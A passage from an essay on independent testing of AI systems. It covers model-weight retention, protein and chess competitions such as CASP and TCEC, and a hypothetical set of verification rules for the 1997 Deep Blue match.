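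In November 2025, Anthropic made a broader promise to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable because a deleted model can never be tested again, but the promise doesn't give outsiders a right to run the stored models.

Storing a model is cheap, but running it takes chips and staff that the company could use for newer models. Old models may also have weaker safeguards. A company could limit the cost and the risk by running a retired model for a week or two each year, only for approved researchers. That would be enough time to repeat an old test or try a new attack.

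Current rules do not require companies to keep a model they have withdrawn. The EU code's duty to monitor a model after release ends when the company takes it off the market. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but not the model itself. A regulator could have a report saying a model was safe and no way to check it. Requiring developers to keep the model for the same period would fix that.

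Publishing the weights solves the problem more completely. For example, anyone can still attack the version of KataGo that lost to the ring trap in 2022. But a developer can't take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous, so publishing works better for Go programs than for models that can break into company networks.

### Contests that no developer can end

Some fields have tests that continue no matter what any one developer decides. Since 1994, scientists who predict the shapes of proteins have competed every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes have been worked out but not published, or soon will be worked out. Entrants receive only each protein's chemical sequence and submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

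DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020. DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but the contest went ahead. Many entrants used methods based on AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released. Testing in the field therefore continued after AlphaFold's success, whereas testing of AlphaGo largely ended when DeepMind retired it.

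CASP can test a secret system because entrants submit predictions and keep their programs private. This works for capability claims when the right answer is hard to produce by other means, as with an unpublished protein shape. It would work badly for safety claims, because anyone can write a polite refusal to a dangerous request and submit it as the model's. A safety contest would need to run the models itself, perhaps in an enclave like the one that held Gemini.

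The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an open computer chess championship that began in 2010, play the programs against one another on the organisers' own hardware and publish every game. They choose the openings for the final and have each program play both sides of each one. These rules remove most of the grounds on which people disputed AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, in which DeepMind ran both programs.

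Nobody can make a developer enter a public competition. An early prototype of Deep Blue played in the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship in Hong Kong and lost to the eventual champion, Fritz, a commercial program running on a PC. IBM did not enter the 1997 version in any such championship, and DeepMind never entered AlphaZero. Organisers also need money. In 2025 *Science* reported that CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

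Contests like these also measure average results and can miss a weakness that no entrant tries to exploit. KataGo could have won a Go championship every year without anyone discovering the ring trap. Organisers could freeze the winning program, let outsiders play it for several months and pay a prize to anyone who found any method that beat it repeatedly.

### The rules applied to Deep Blue

Suppose IBM and Kasparov had agreed to four rules before their match in New York in May 1997:

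| Rule | What it would have settled | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named version, with a record of every change | Whether Kasparov faced the same machine in each game | A little paperwork |
| Logs lodged with a neutral party after each game | What the machine had calculated before its disputed moves | Almost nothing |
| A summer of outside testing | How strong the machine was, and whether it had weaknesses people could exploit | Staff, machine time and players' fees |
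| A ten-game rematch within a year | Whether Kasparov could do better after studying the machine | Another prize fund, and the risk of losing |

IBM could have followed the first rule and still repaired its machine between games. The team had a good reason to fix the bug that caused an odd move in the first game. But it could have recorded each change and kept a copy of the old program, so that later testers would know which version had played each game.

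The logs would have removed most of the suspicion about the second game. The neutral party could have kept them sealed until after the rematch, which would have addressed IBM's fair concern that they would help Kasparov prepare. An observer in the machine room during play would have made it much harder to claim that IBM had altered the logs before handing them over.

The summer of testing would have produced the most evidence. If Deep Blue had played one full-length game a day on 65 of the 92 days in June, July and August, against grandmasters with known ratings, the margin of error on its average score would have been about eight percentage points, compared with 27 for the match in New York. The results would have given it a fairly reliable rating without requiring Kasparov to play.

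Testers could have used the other 27 days to set up positions of their own and take back moves, as Joel Benjamin had done for IBM. They could have switched off the opening library to see whether the machine still played the knight sacrifice that won the last game. For the testing to be independent, someone other than IBM, such as the chess federation FIDE, would have had to choose the testers and let them publish their findings.

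IBM would have had to keep a few engineers on the project and delay the machine's other work by up to three months. It could have afforded the engineers, given the publicity it had already gained. A grandmaster might also have found a simple way to win, which would have embarrassed IBM and hurt its business, but that possibility is why the test would have been worth running.

Even if Deep Blue had scored at the same rate over ten more games, the rematch would not have settled which player was stronger. The combined estimate would still have run from about 60 rating points behind Kasparov to about 190 ahead. The rematch would mainly have shown whether Kasparov could find weaknesses, as he had in Philadelphia, after studying the games and logs from New York. The neutral party would therefore have had to give him the logs before the rematch, and IBM could reasonably have asked for time to improve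 its machine in return. The two sides would have had to choose between a fair retest of the old machine and an even contest with a new one.

Some objections would remain under all four rules. Human testers might have missed a weakness that only a purpose-built attacker could find, as Go players did with KataGo for years. No number of games would have shown that Deep Blue was intelligent in any general sense. IBM might also have refused to play in 1997 on these terms, and the public would then have learned less than it did.

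A more flexible agreement could have reduced that last risk. It could have let either side decline the rematch, but required IBM, if it declined, to release the logs and open the machine for the summer. IBM could then have moved on from chess matches, as it wanted to, without ending the testing. If Kasparov had declined, as his agent did when Hsu offered him a match two years later, he would have had to stop saying that IBM was avoiding him.
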